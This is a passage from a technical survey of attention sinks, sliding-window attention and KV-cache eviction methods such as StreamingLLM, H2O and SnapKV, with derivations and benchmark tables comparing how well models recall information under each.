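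This doesn't contradict the other recall tests, which were harder. DeLise and Cromelin tested recall at most 256 tokens beyond the window, whereas Cao and colleagues tested it at least 2,000 tokens beyond theirs. Picking one of four codes also takes much less information than reproducing a five-digit number. In StreamEval, where the model must tell many similar facts apart, Llama 2 scored zero at a distance of 2,300 tokens, only about 250 tokens beyond the cache. For models trained with full attention, it is safest to assume that a specific fact is lost once it leaves the cache, though its general influence on later text may persist.

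### Use in current software

Developers adopted StreamingLLM quickly. According to MIT HAN Lab, Intel added it in October 2023 to its software for running language models, Hugging Face added it that December to its widely used Transformers library, and Nvidia added it in January 2024 to TensorRT-LLM.

Hugging Face deprecated SinkCache, its version of this method, and in June 2025 moved it from the main library to a separate repository (*move SinkCache to a custom_generate repo*, 2025). The description in *sink_cache* warns that the model can no longer generate text that depends on discarded context.

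*BellowsKV* (2026) reports that nearly every eviction method since StreamingLLM exempts the sink tokens and a recent window, then chooses which of the remaining tokens to keep, for instance by how much attention they have received. *StreamingVLM* (2025), a system for commenting on live video, keeps 512 initial tokens, including the system prompt, along with the 512 most recent text tokens and the last 16 seconds of video. Keeping this many initial tokens preserves instructions as well as stabilizing attention. Like StreamingLLM, the system keeps position numbers within a fixed range.

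Plain windows are still used. NVIDIA's *Long Sequences*, part of the TensorRT-LLM documentation, describes a circular cache that stores only the last *N* tokens and mentions no reserved place for initial tokens. Users can set a different *N* for each layer. This cache suits layers trained with the same window. If a user sets a short window for a model trained with full attention, the first tokens leave the cache, and the model may fail as Llama 2 did in 2023.

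## Models trained with sliding-window layers

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to itself and the *w* − 1 tokens before it, during both training and use. Mistral 7B v0.1, released in 2023, has a window of 4,096 tokens in all 32 of its layers. Kannekanti, Chavan and Sandilya (2026), in *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size*, found that its KV cache stops growing at 512 MiB. Without the window, the cache would reach 4 GiB at 32K tokens. Window attention saves the same memory in a model trained with full attention, but Mistral 7B, unlike such a model, keeps working when the first token leaves the window.

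### Why these models need not collapse

In training with full attention, every position can attend to the first token, so training doesn't penalize a model for depending on it. If developers instead train with a window on texts longer than the window, many positions can't attend to the first token. Heads that relied on it would make the predictions worse at those positions, so training pushes the model toward weights that work without it. A layer with a window of *w* tokens also never compares tokens more than *w* − 1 positions apart, so a longer text doesn't introduce distances the layer wasn't trained on.

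Models trained with sliding windows can still perform somewhat worse when the sink is out of view, since the oldest visible token usually doesn't replace it, as Gu and colleagues found. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes tests on a 32-billion-parameter model. Training with 128-token windows in most layers avoided a collapse, but the model scored 54.9 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 57.3 for full attention throughout. Adding a learned sink term to the softmax raised the windowed model's score to 58.3.

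Kannekanti and colleagues also tested the reverse change, removing the window from Mistral, which was trained with one. They hid a five-digit number at five depths in filler text and asked the model for it at the end, 15 times for each text length.

| Prompt length | Correct with the window | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 4K tokens | 15 | 15 |
| 8K tokens | 8 | 15 |
| 16K tokens | 3 | 0 |
| 32K tokens | 3 | 0 |

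Removing Mistral's sliding window helps at 8K tokens, the context length its developers list. On longer texts, the model without a window produces repetitive nonsense, even when the number it has to find is only about 1,650 tokens from the end. Unfamiliar distances between tokens are a likely reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate them. With the window, Mistral still finds numbers that lie inside it. Llama 2, by contrast, failed when researchers imposed a window.

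### How far information can travel

Information can travel further than one window because a model has many layers. In the first layer, a token collects information from up to *w* − 1 positions back. In the second, it attends to tokens that have already collected information from *w* − 1 positions before them. Each layer therefore extends the reach by *w* − 1 positions, and after *L* layers

$$\text{reach} = L\,(w-1)$$

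*LT2* (2026) proves this by induction. Suppose the formula holds for *L* − 1 layers. In layer *L*, token *i* can attend as far back as position *i* − (*w* − 1), and that token's state depends on inputs up to (*L* − 1)(*w* − 1) positions before it. The two distances add up to *L*(*w* − 1). For Mistral, this is 32 × 4,095 = 131,040 positions, which matches the span of about 131K tokens its developers gave.

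A small example with four tokens, a window of two and no residual connections shows how the weights develop. The first token attends only to itself, and every other token splits its weight equally between itself and the token before it. The table shows how much each input contributes to the last token.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
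| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The row for two layers is the average of what tokens 3 and 4 held after one layer, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). Token 1 contributes only after three layers, because it is three positions back and each layer extends the reach by one position. The only route to it takes one step back in every layer, so its share is 0.5³ = 0.125. Token 2 has three routes, because the information can stay in place in any one of the three layers.

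*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that the first token's share approaches one as layers are added, even under a sliding window, though more slowly when the window is narrow.

### Why effective reach is shorter

The formula gives the maximum distance at which influence is possible, not its strength. Guangxuan Xiao, the lead author of the StreamingLLM paper, estimated the strength in 2025. According to MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far*, the effective reach is proportional to the window size and doesn't grow with the number of layers. *what i've been reading* (2025), a researcher's reading notes, explains the argument, which rests on dilution and residual connections.

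Dilution follows from averaging. If every token spreads its attention evenly over its window, each layer moves the source back by a random distance between 0 and *w* − 1. After many layers, the total distance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about

$$0.29\,w\sqrt{L}$$

For Mistral's dimensions, this spread is about 6,700 tokens. It measures only the width of the curve, although the notes treat it as a measure of the effective range. The center of the curve moves back by (*w* − 1)/2 positions per layer, so after 32 layers it is about 65,500 tokens back. In the four-token example, the average source likewise moves from half a position back after one layer to one and a half after three. Dilution alone therefore doesn't keep the sources close, though it does make each token's share tiny, at most about 0.00006 in this case.

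Residual connections keep the sources close, because a token retains most of its own state in each layer. Xiao's simplified model gives the old state a weight α, typically 0.9 to 0.99, and the attention output the remaining 1 − α. Information from *d* positions back needs roughly *d*/*w* attention steps or more, and each step multiplies it by 1 − α. This leads to the proposed bound

$$\text{influence}(d) \le C\,(1-\alpha)^{d/w}$$

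where *C* is a constant. The exponential part falls to 1 percent at a distance of about 2*w* if α is 0.9, and about 1.5*w* if α is 0.95. As the number of layers doesn't appear in the formula, adding layers shouldn't help.

This last conclusion is too strong because the attention steps can occur in many different combinations of layers. With 32 layers and α = 0.9, a route with attention steps in only three particular layers has a weight of about 0.00005, but the 4,960 possible choices of three layers together carry 23 percent of the total weight. In Xiao's model, the average source lies *L*(1 − α)(*w* − 1)/2 positions back, which is 1.6 windows for 32 layers and 3.2 windows for 64. Depth therefore extends the range, although the average distance is only 5 percent of the theoretical reach.

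Yang (2026), in *Post-Boundary Bridge*, makes the general objection using the weights from the four-token example. After 20 layers, a single route to a source ten positions back has a weight of about one in a million, but there are 184,756 such routes, and their weights add up to 0.18. Yang also points out that a head attending sharply to one token can pass on that token's information almost undiluted. A trained model's effective reach therefore has to be measured.

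### Recall beyond the window

Mistral's recall ends almost exactly at the edge of its window. Kannekanti and colleagues moved the hidden number in small steps around 4,096 tokens from the end of the prompt. The model found it in all 72 trials when it was within 4,089 tokens of the end, and in none of the 62 when it was 4,098 or more tokens away. Just outside the window, the model usually answered with a sequence such as "1234567890". When the team switched off the window in 8K-token prompts, the model, with its weights unchanged, found the number at every distance tested, so the window caused the failures.

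Across all the tests, the windowed model failed all 92 trials in which the number was outside the window, although the number was always within its theoretical reach. Some information from outside the window probably does reach the model, since Mistral did well just outside the cache in DeLise and Cromelin's easier four-option test.

Yang trained a model with 200 million parameters from scratch, with a 128-token window in all 20 layers, which gave it a reach of 2,540 positions. The model had to identify a word hidden 128 to 7,168 tokens back, again from four options. Seven of the 15 distances were within reach, but accuracy was 25.2 percent, no better than guessing. The same model with full attention in every layer reached 52.4 percent. Perplexity differed far less, at 23.3 compared with 21.5.

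Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) report contrary evidence in *PowerAttention*. They adapted Qwen2-7B, which was trained with full attention, to sliding windows and then trained it specifically to retrieve hidden numbers. Its recall "closely matches the theoretical receptive field growth", meaning it extended about as far as the layers could carry information. Stacked windows can evidently relay exact facts if training rewards it, but training on ordinary text probably does so too rarely, since most words are predictable from nearby text.

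### How current models combine window and full-attention layers

Most recent designs use window layers for most of the stack and insert a full-attention layer every few layers, so they don't depend on such relays. Google DeepMind's Gemma models are an influential example. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports five window layers for each full-attention layer, or four in the smallest model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models alternate the two kinds, with a window of 128 tokens.

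The table's counts for Gemma 4 E4B come from *AnchorCredit* (2026), and those for the last two models come from their own reports, *ZGCM-1* (2026) and *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026). The last column applies the reach formula to the window layers alone.

| Model | Window layers | Full-attention layers | Window | Reach of window layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 32 | 0 | 4,096 | 131,040 |
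| MiMo-V2-Flash | 39 | 9 | 128 | 4,953 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 35 | 7 | 512 | 17,885 |
| ZGCM-1 | 27 | 5 | 128 | 3,429 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 39 | 13 | 2,048 | 79,833 |

Window sizes don't follow a single trend. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 4B had a window of 1,024 tokens, twice that of Gemma 4 E4B. Mistral removed the window in the next version of its 7B model and extended the context to 32K tokens.

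The order of the layers also varies. MiMo-V2-Flash begins with a full-attention layer, which its developers say stabilizes early learning. ZGCM-1 has its full-attention layers at positions 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 and ends with two window layers.

Some models also handle position differently in the two kinds of layer. Gemma 4 uses ordinary rotary encoding in the window layers but only partial rotary encoding in the full-attention layers. Muse Glimmer uses no position encoding in its full-attention layers, which rely on the position information that the window layers have already added to the hidden states. Its developers say this makes the model easier to extend to longer texts.

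*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that combines sliding-window and global attention within the same layer. All 40 layers have a 128-token window, and all but the first two also have a global branch that selects up to 512 stored entries from the whole context.

### Which positions depend on full attention

In a model that mixes sliding-window and full-attention layers, how an earlier token can contribute to the current one depends on the distance between them. In every layer, the current token can attend directly to tokens up to *w* − 1 positions back. Window layers can only relay information from more distant tokens through the tokens in between. Tokens beyond the reach in the last column of the table can contribute only through a full-attention layer.

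For MiMo-V2-Flash, this limit is 4,953 positions in a context of up to 256K tokens. The model can therefore reach about 98 percent of a full context only through nine of its 48 layers, those with full attention. The recall tests suggest that it also needs these layers to recall exact facts from anywhere beyond the 128-token window. Once the first token has left the window, only heads in these layers can use it as a sink.

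The window layers still help the model use distant facts, because they combine each token with its neighbors before a full-attention layer reads it from far away. For example, if a text says that Alice's ribbon was red, the window layers can attach the owner and the object to the token for "red". A full-attention layer can then find that token when the model processes a question about Alice's ribbon.

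DeepSeek offers evidence from a large model that relaying information between windows contributes little when global attention is available. To save storage, its system sometimes discards the window layers' cached keys and values and has to rebuild them. Rebuilding them exactly for the 20 layers in the upper half of the model would require processing the last 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens of the prompt. DeepSeek processes only the last 128 and reports a negligible loss of quality. But it gives no separate figures for this comparison, and it simulated the shortcut during later training, so the model may have adapted to it.

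### What changes with the window size

Xiaomi's developers found that recall was worse with a larger window, even though each layer could attend to more text. They trained versions of their 32-billion-parameter model with full attention throughout and with two window sizes, then tested them on three long-text benchmarks. RULER combines several retrieval tasks, NoLiMa uses questions that share few words with the evidence, and MRCR requires the model to retrieve one of several similar passages from a long conversation.

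| Design | RULER, 32K tokens | NoLiMa | MRCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention in every layer | 89.4 | 49.7 | 32.5 |
| Mixed, 128-token window | 89.4 | 51.2 | 34.4 |
| Mixed, 512-token window | 84.7 | 38.5 | 19.6 |

Both mixed versions included the learned sink. The developers hypothesize that a small window forces the window layers to learn local patterns and leave distant text to the full-attention layers. They suggest that with a larger window, the window layers take over some of the distant text but handle it less well. They note that the results come from their particular setup.

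*Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* reports that larger windows also hurt long-context performance in a model that combines sliding-window layers with recurrent layers, which carry a fixed-size memory. The paper attributes this to short windows forcing the model to train that memory better.

Yang compared ordinary sliding windows with a design that cuts some of the connections within them. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens, and only the first half of each block can attend to the end of the previous one. When all 20 layers were local, ordinary windows reached 54 percent accuracy on another four-option retrieval test, compared with 47 percent for the reduced design. The ranking reversed when every fourth layer had full attention, with the reduced design at 81 percent and ordinary windows at 77 percent.

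Developers haven't settled on very small windows. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports tests of several layouts with a window of 512 tokens. The developers chose three window layers for every full-attention layer, with additional query heads in the window layers, because this layout needed little computation and performed stably on long contexts.

### How many full-attention layers a model needs

A few full-attention layers can be enough for good recall, but a single one may not be. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) tested this in a 3-billion-parameter hybrid model with three full-attention layers, replacing one or two of them with 8K-window layers and continuing training on 29K-token contexts. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, but with only one full-attention layer left, the model became much worse at finding hidden facts in longer contexts. The paper recommends keeping at least two full-attention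 layers.

In Yang's 200-million-parameter model, giving five of the 20 layers full attention raised accuracy on the hidden-word test from 25.2 to 53.7 percent, slightly above the 52.4 percent for full attention in every layer. In a model with about 2 billion parameters, the reduced local design with five full-attention layers reached 46 percent at distances of 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, compared with 41 percent for full attention in every layer. However, in one of the smaller models, full attention in every layer did better at the greatest distance.

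The ratio of sliding-window to full-attention layers doesn't determine recall by itself. Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B both have five window layers for each full-attention layer, but on a version of MRCR with eight similar passages and 128K tokens of text, Gemma 3 scored 13.5 and Gemma 4 scored 66.4. The models also differ in size, training and position encoding, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the improvement.

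## Pruning the cache by attention score

StreamingLLM discards tokens by position alone, so it drops a crucial date in the middle of a document as readily as filler. Other schemes keep the tokens that received the most attention, using weights the model has already computed. The two best known, H2O and SnapKV, count attention from different parts of the text, and this largely determines which positions they discard.

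### How H2O works

Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) observed in *H2O* that most attention weights are tiny. In Meta's OPT models, more than 95 percent of the weights in almost every layer were below one percent of the largest weight from the same query. A small group of tokens, which the team called heavy hitters, received far more total attention than the rest. Masking these tokens made accuracy fall sharply.

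H2O, short for "heavy-hitter oracle", keeps a running total for each cached token in each head. At every generation step it does the following:

1. It adds the new token's attention weights to the totals of the tokens that received them.
2. If the cache exceeds its budget, it looks for the lowest total among all tokens outside a window of recent ones.
3. It evicts the token with that total, permanently.

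The recent window is necessary because a new token has had little time to collect attention. In the paper's example, the cache has room for three tokens, and after the fourth step H2O evicts the third token.

Ideally, the totals would include attention from future tokens, which don't exist yet. Zhang and colleagues found that with a cache 20 percent of the full size, totals based on past attention alone worked as well as totals that included future attention.

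H2O has no special rule for the attention sink but usually keeps it. According to Su and colleagues, the first token often receives the highest weight in 98 percent of heads in Llama and other widely used models, so few tokens accumulate a higher total.

### Why running totals favor early tokens

Even when every token spreads its attention equally, earlier tokens receive more of it because more queries can attend to them. With eight tokens, token 1 receives 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/8 = 2.72 and token 8 receives only 0.125, so the first token's score is almost 22 times the last's, although it is no more important.

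Dividing each token's total attention score by the number of queries that could attend to it narrows the gap to 0.34 against 0.125. A gap remains because the early queries spread their attention over fewer tokens, so each token received a larger share.

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AhaKV*, prove the general case for queries and keys with independent random components. All tokens visible to a query then have the same expected weight, so the expected totals *S* of neighboring tokens differ only by the weight that the earlier one gives itself:

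$$\mathbb{E}[S_j]-\mathbb{E}[S_{j+1}] = \mathbb{E}[a_{jj}] = \frac{1}{j}$$

In one Llama 2 head, on a 3,600-token text, H2O evicted a disproportionate share of the tokens after position 1,500.

During generation, the bias toward earlier tokens can make H2O behave like StreamingLLM. Suppose the cache holds 1,000 tokens, with 500 places reserved for recent ones, and attention is again equal. The token that has just left the recent window always has the lowest total attention score, so H2O evicts it. The cache then holds the first 500 tokens and the last 500, however long the text becomes. Real attention is uneven, so some later tokens displace earlier ones, but they have to overcome the extra score that earlier tokens have accumulated only because they are older.

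### How SnapKV works

SnapKV counts attention only from the end of the prompt. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *SnapKV*, found that the tokens to which the last part of a prompt attends most are largely the ones to which the model attends while writing its answer. The method therefore selects tokens once, after the model has processed the whole prompt and before it generates anything:

1. It takes the last tokens of the prompt, typically 16 to 64, as an observation window.
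2. In each head, it adds up the attention that the window gives to each earlier token.
3. It smooths the scores, for instance by giving each token the highest score found within a few positions of it.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens in each head, together with the whole window, and evicts the rest of the prompt.

The smoothing preserves neighboring tokens that belong together. Without it, a head might keep the country code of a phone number but lose the remaining digits, and the model would generate made-up ones.

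SnapKV doesn't evict generated tokens, so the cache still grows during a long answer. *ForesightKV* (2026) describes an adaptation for models that write long chains of reasoning. The adapted version repeats the selection at fixed intervals, using the attention of the last eight tokens.

If each query spread its attention equally, every token before the observation window would get the same score, because the same queries attend to all of them. Tokens inside the window would score lower, because fewer queries can attend to them. *KV-Compress* (2024) gives this as the reason for exempting them from eviction.

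### Other corrections

Researchers have proposed several other ways to make the scores comparable. The table applies them to the eight tokens with equal attention. A perfect correction would give every token the same score.

| Token | Running total | Average per query | Forgetting factor of 0.5 | Last two queries only | No causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.340 | 0.305 | 0.268 | 1 |
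| 2 | 1.718 | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.268 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.885 | 0.177 | 0.279 | 0.268 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.435 | 0.145 | 0.238 | 0.268 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.268 | 0.134 | 0.196 | 0.268 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 |

In *Learning how to Forget*, Seeger, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide each token's total by the time it has spent in the cache. This works better during generation than the table suggests. Once a cache of fixed size is full, every query divides its attention among the same number of tokens, so tokens that arrive later no longer gain an advantage from receiving attention from early queries.

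A forgetting factor is a number below one that multiplies each token's accumulated attention score at every step, so older attention counts less and less. The survey *Cognitive Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method under the name A2SF. A factor near one leaves the bias toward earlier tokens almost intact, while a small factor has nearly the same effect as counting only the latest queries.

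*AhaKV* scores tokens using only recent queries, as SnapKV does. It also sharpens the softmax as the text grows and multiplies each score by a measure of the value vector's length.

*Compactor* (2025) computes a separate set of attention weights without the causal mask, only for scoring. Every token then receives a weight from every other token, including those before it, which removes the tilt in the example. However, the scores also include attention that the model never uses when it generates text. *AccKV* (2025), a method for models that process audio and video, keeps the mask and redistributes the attention scores to offset the tilt.

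Gu, Jiang and colleagues compared several methods on LongBench with a cache of 1,000 tokens, or 720 for Llama 2. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | SnapKV | AhaKV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9 | 33.6 | 38.9 | 41.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 42.5 | 32.5 | 36.2 | 41.3 | 41.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 27.3 | 23.3 | 24.5 | 26.4 | 26.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 33.3 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 32.4 | 33.1 |

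Choosing which tokens to keep by attention score clearly beats always keeping the initial and most recent ones, and scoring tokens by the attention they get from recent queries beats using a running total. The difference is largest when the model has to find a particular passage. On that task, Qwen2 scored 39.3 with the full cache, 38.5 with SnapKV and 22.7 with H2O. Li, Huang and colleagues likewise found that, with Mistral 7B, SnapKV keeping 1,024 tokens beat H2O keeping 4,096 on 11 of 16 tasks.

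Only part of this gain comes from removing the tilt. SnapKV's window often contains the question, so its scores also reflect which earlier tokens are relevant to the answer. When Gu, Jiang and colleagues removed only the restriction to recent queries from their method, the average score on five tasks with Llama 2 fell from 50.6 to 49.3. Removing the value lengths instead lowered it slightly more, to 49.1.

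*A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) defines a token's direct contribution as the attention it will receive times the length of its value vector, and uses the token's key to estimate that attention. A sink scores low because its value vector is small, so a method that relied on direct contribution alone could discard the one token that keeps the head stable.

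H2O's weaker results don't necessarily apply to models trained to work with eviction. When Seeger and colleagues fine-tuned models with the eviction rule in place, variants of H2O did better than the other rules they tried. They attribute H2O's limited use in practice mostly to speed, since the fast software for computing attention doesn't return the totals that H2O needs, though their own version of that software does.

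### When the tilt reverses

Some corrections for the bias toward earlier context go too far and favor later text. Tokens tend to attend to nearby tokens, so averaging over many distant queries lowers an early token's score.

Suppose a prompt contains two unrelated instructions of 100 tokens each, and tokens attend only within their own instruction, in the same pattern. Corresponding tokens in the two instructions then have equal running totals. Averaging divides each total by the number of queries that could attend to the token, which is 200 for the first token of the first instruction but only 100 for the first token of the second. The earlier token therefore gets half the score of its counterpart, and tokens further into the first instruction get an even smaller fraction of their counterparts' scores.

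SnapKV has a similar problem when its window lies entirely within the second instruction. Tokens in the window are unlikely to attend much to the first instruction, even if it is important for the answer.

The same mechanism makes SnapKV depend on the question. Li, Huang and colleagues found that different questions about one document made different tokens important. If a user later asks about another part of the document, SnapKV may already have discarded the tokens needed to answer. *Compactor* notes that SnapKV works especially well when the window contains the question. Li, Huang and colleagues report that the selected tokens closely matched those used in the answer even when the question came before the document, but that test measured overlap in attention, not whether the answers were correct.

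The position of evidence seems to matter little when the question asks about that evidence. Li, Huang and colleagues placed relevant documents at the beginning, middle or end of the context and tested Cohere's 35-billion-parameter Command-R with a cache of 4,096 tokens. In contexts of about 8,000 tokens, SnapKV changed accuracy by −1.8, 0 and −3.4 percent, respectively, relative to the full cache. At about 24,000 tokens, accuracy rose by 4.9, 4.9 and 6.4 percent, perhaps because eviction removed distracting documents. There was no consistent penalty for early evidence across the two lengths.

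### Which instructions a pruned model forgets

Instructions are more vulnerable to pruning than evidence because a later question often doesn't refer to them. Chen and colleagues tested system prompts that contained a task instruction and a secrecy instruction, and also counted how many tokens of each instruction the methods kept. They used 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, and pruned the prompts before the user's request arrived.

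StreamingLLM, SnapKV and H2O all kept more of whichever instruction came second. H2O's total attention scores usually favor earlier tokens, but the version Chen and colleagues used divides each total by the number of later queries. Two studies of "H2O" can therefore find opposite position effects.

Two other methods, TOVA and K-Norm, behaved differently. TOVA keeps the tokens that the last token attends to most. It tended to preserve the secrecy instruction whichever instruction came first, and Chen and colleagues speculate that the instruction's commanding tone attracted attention. K-Norm doesn't use attention scores. It evicts tokens with long key vectors, because tokens that receive much attention tend to have short ones. It kept slightly more of the earlier instruction.

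Chen and colleagues tested two repairs. Fair eviction removes the same share of tokens from each instruction, and whitelisting protects chosen words from eviction, here the core of the secrecy instruction. Both leave the size of the cache unchanged. The table shows the improvement when the secrecy instruction came first, averaged over compression ratios that evict 40 to 70 percent of tokens. The improvement is the mean of the gain in following the task and the reduction in leaked text, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

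| Method | Fair eviction, Llama3 8B | Fair eviction, Qwen2.5 14B | Whitelisting, Llama3 8B | Whitelisting, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.220 | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.169 |
| SnapKV | 0.047 | 0.048 | 0.051 | 0.124 |
| TOVA | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.070 |
| H2O | 0.006 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.114 |
| K-Norm | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.082 |

Fair eviction helps StreamingLLM a great deal and SnapKV somewhat. For H2O on Llama3, the gain is smaller than its variation across compression ratios. Evicting evenly from both instructions isn't enough by itself. K-Norm already came closest to doing so, but models using it followed instructions much worse than with the other methods because it kept the wrong words from each instruction.

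Whitelisting addresses that problem, but someone has to know in advance which words matter. Fair eviction requires knowing where each instruction begins and ends, and assuming that all instructions are equally important. This is feasible for a fixed system prompt but much harder in an open-ended conversation.

### Protecting both ends of the prompt

A simpler fix is to protect a block of tokens at each end of the prompt from eviction. Garcia (2026), in *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need*, tested this approach with seven eviction rules. In the main test, Qwen2.5-3B answered 162 LongBench questions with prompts of up to 1,920 tokens. The cache held 256 tokens, about 13 percent of the longest prompts, and the protected version always kept the first 26 and last 26 tokens of the prompt. The scores, from 0 to 1, measure word overlap with the correct answer.

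| Eviction rule | No protection | Both ends protected |
|---|---|---|
| H2O | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| SnapKV | 0.038 | 0.290 |
| Least recently used | 0.011 | 0.282 |
| Random | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| StreamingLLM | 0.027 | 0.184 |

With the full cache, the model scored 0.315, so protecting the ends recovers most of the lost quality even when the remaining evictions are random. Protecting both ends worked better than protecting only one. With the least-recently-used rule, protecting 26 tokens at each end gave 0.283, compared with 0.175 for 52 at the beginning and 0.191 for 52 at the end.

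In a pilot with 30 prompts, Garcia found that the first token received about 75 percent of the attention going to the beginning of the prompt. The other tokens near the ends of the prompt, including the system instruction, the question and the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, received only about 0.41 times as much attention as they would if it were spread equally. Pruning by attention score therefore keeps the sink but tends to evict these other tokens, although the model needs them to carry out the task.

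The collapse without protection makes the published methods look weaker than they are, because Garcia's basic versions of H2O and SnapKV lack the recent window that both normally keep, and this window usually contains the question. StreamingLLM's score of almost zero is also hard to explain, since its recent window should have preserved the question in a cache of 256 tokens. Some of the failure may therefore come from the test setup.

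Garcia inspected the reference code for H2O, SnapKV and two newer methods, Ada-KV and QUEST. All four keep recent tokens, but none reserves a place for the first ones. The sink therefore survives only if its score is high enough, which contradicts the claim in *BellowsKV* that nearly every eviction method since StreamingLLM exempts it.

The choice of scoring rule still matters when both ends of the context are protected from eviction. On Mistral 7B, with the same cache size, the least-recently-used rule reached 0.188 and a rule based on simplified attention scores reached about 0.20. A version of Ada-KV that chooses tokens separately for each head reached 0.223, close to the full cache's 0.234.

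Protection helps much less when the answer lies deep in a long text. Garcia hid facts in texts of about 64,000 tokens and gave Qwen3-4B a cache of 4,096 tokens. The least-recently-used rule reached 35 percent of the full-cache score without protection and 40 percent with it. H2O reached 0 percent without protection and 8 percent with it, and doubling its cache raised the protected result only to 12 percent. This is probably because few tokens attend to an isolated fact before the question arrives, so the fact's running total of attention stays low.

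## Why stacked layers favour early positions

A running total of the attention each token receives favours early tokens because more queries can attend to them. Stacked layers give early tokens a further advantage that doesn't appear in a single layer's attention weights. From the second layer on, a token attends to hidden states that contain information from earlier tokens. It receives information from the early tokens both directly and through every token in between, even if no head has an attention sink.

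### Four tokens with equal attention

Suppose that each of four tokens spreads its attention equally over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, token 4 is an equal mixture of all four inputs. In the second layer, it averages the four hidden states from the first. Token 1 makes up all of the first state, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth, so its share of the result is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52. Token 4's input makes up a quarter of the fourth state and is absent from the others, so its share is a quarter of a quarter, or 0.06.

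The table also shows what happens when a residual connection carries part of each token's old state past the attention step.

| Layers | Share carried by the residual path | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
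| 8 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

Without a residual path, the first token quickly dominates. When the residual path carries half of the signal, two layers produce a U shape, in which the tokens at both ends outweigh those between them. The U is almost gone after four layers and has disappeared after eight. If attention supplies only a tenth of each update, the U is still clear after eight layers.

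Researchers call this calculation attention rollout. Let *A* be a layer's matrix of attention weights, *I* the identity matrix, which leaves every token as it was, and λ the share of the update that comes from attention. Rollout multiplies the layers together:

$$P = R^{(T)}\cdots R^{(2)}R^{(1)}, \qquad R^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

The last row of *P* estimates how much each input position contributes to the last token after *T* layers. Rollout leaves out the feed-forward sublayers and, in its basic form, the value vectors. Basic rollout therefore counts a sink with a near-zero value vector as a large contributor, although the sink adds almost nothing.

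### The collapse theorems

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that the first token's share approaches one as the number of layers grows, whatever the text. The theorem covers attention layers with one head and no residual connections, feed-forward parts or position encoding. It assumes that the query and key matrices stay below a fixed size in every layer, and that the product of the value matrices does too. The attention scores then stay within a fixed range, so the softmax gives each visible token at least some minimum weight ε. For every position *j* after the first, the share of token *j* in token *i* after *t* + 1 layers satisfies

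$$P_{ij}^{(t)} \le C\,\bigl(1-(j-1)\,\varepsilon\bigr)^{t}$$

with a constant *C* below one. The proof follows the weight backward through the layers. In each layer, a token gives at least (*j* − 1)ε of its attention to the tokens before *j*. The causal mask prevents those tokens from containing anything from *j*, so that part of the weight can never lead back to it. What remains for *j* shrinks by at least this fraction in every layer.

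The theorem's guarantee can be far weaker than the actual effect. In a text of 1,000 tokens, ε can't exceed 0.001, so after 32 layers the theorem guarantees only that the second token's share is at most about 97 percent. If attention is exactly equal, the first token's share is above 99.99 percent at that depth.

A sliding window of *w* tokens slows the collapse, because information from the first of *N* tokens takes (*N* − 1)/(*w* − 1) layers, rounded up, to reach the last. With Mistral 7B's window of 4,096 tokens, this takes eight layers for a text of 32,000 tokens. With a window, the bound shrinks once per block of layers instead of once per layer, and by a smaller fraction each time.

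The remaining theorem concerns prefix masks, which let the first *K* tokens all attend to each other while later tokens follow the usual causal rule. The total share of these *K* tokens approaches one, and each of them keeps a share above some positive minimum. None of them can dominate by attending only to itself, since each contains information from the others.

The paper connects these results to attention sinks. Gu and colleagues found that models with a prefix mask form sinks on all the prefix tokens, and that models with a sliding window form them on the first token of the text instead of the first token in each window. The theorems identify the same tokens, but they don't explain why a head would give one of them a large weight. In the four-token example, the first token comes to dominate the rollout although no head gives it more than its even share.

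The attention sink develops only through training. In one of the paper's own two-layer networks, trained without position encoding, the last of 17 tokens spread its attention almost equally in the first layer. In the second layer, it put 72 percent of its attention on the first token.

### Depth against distance decay

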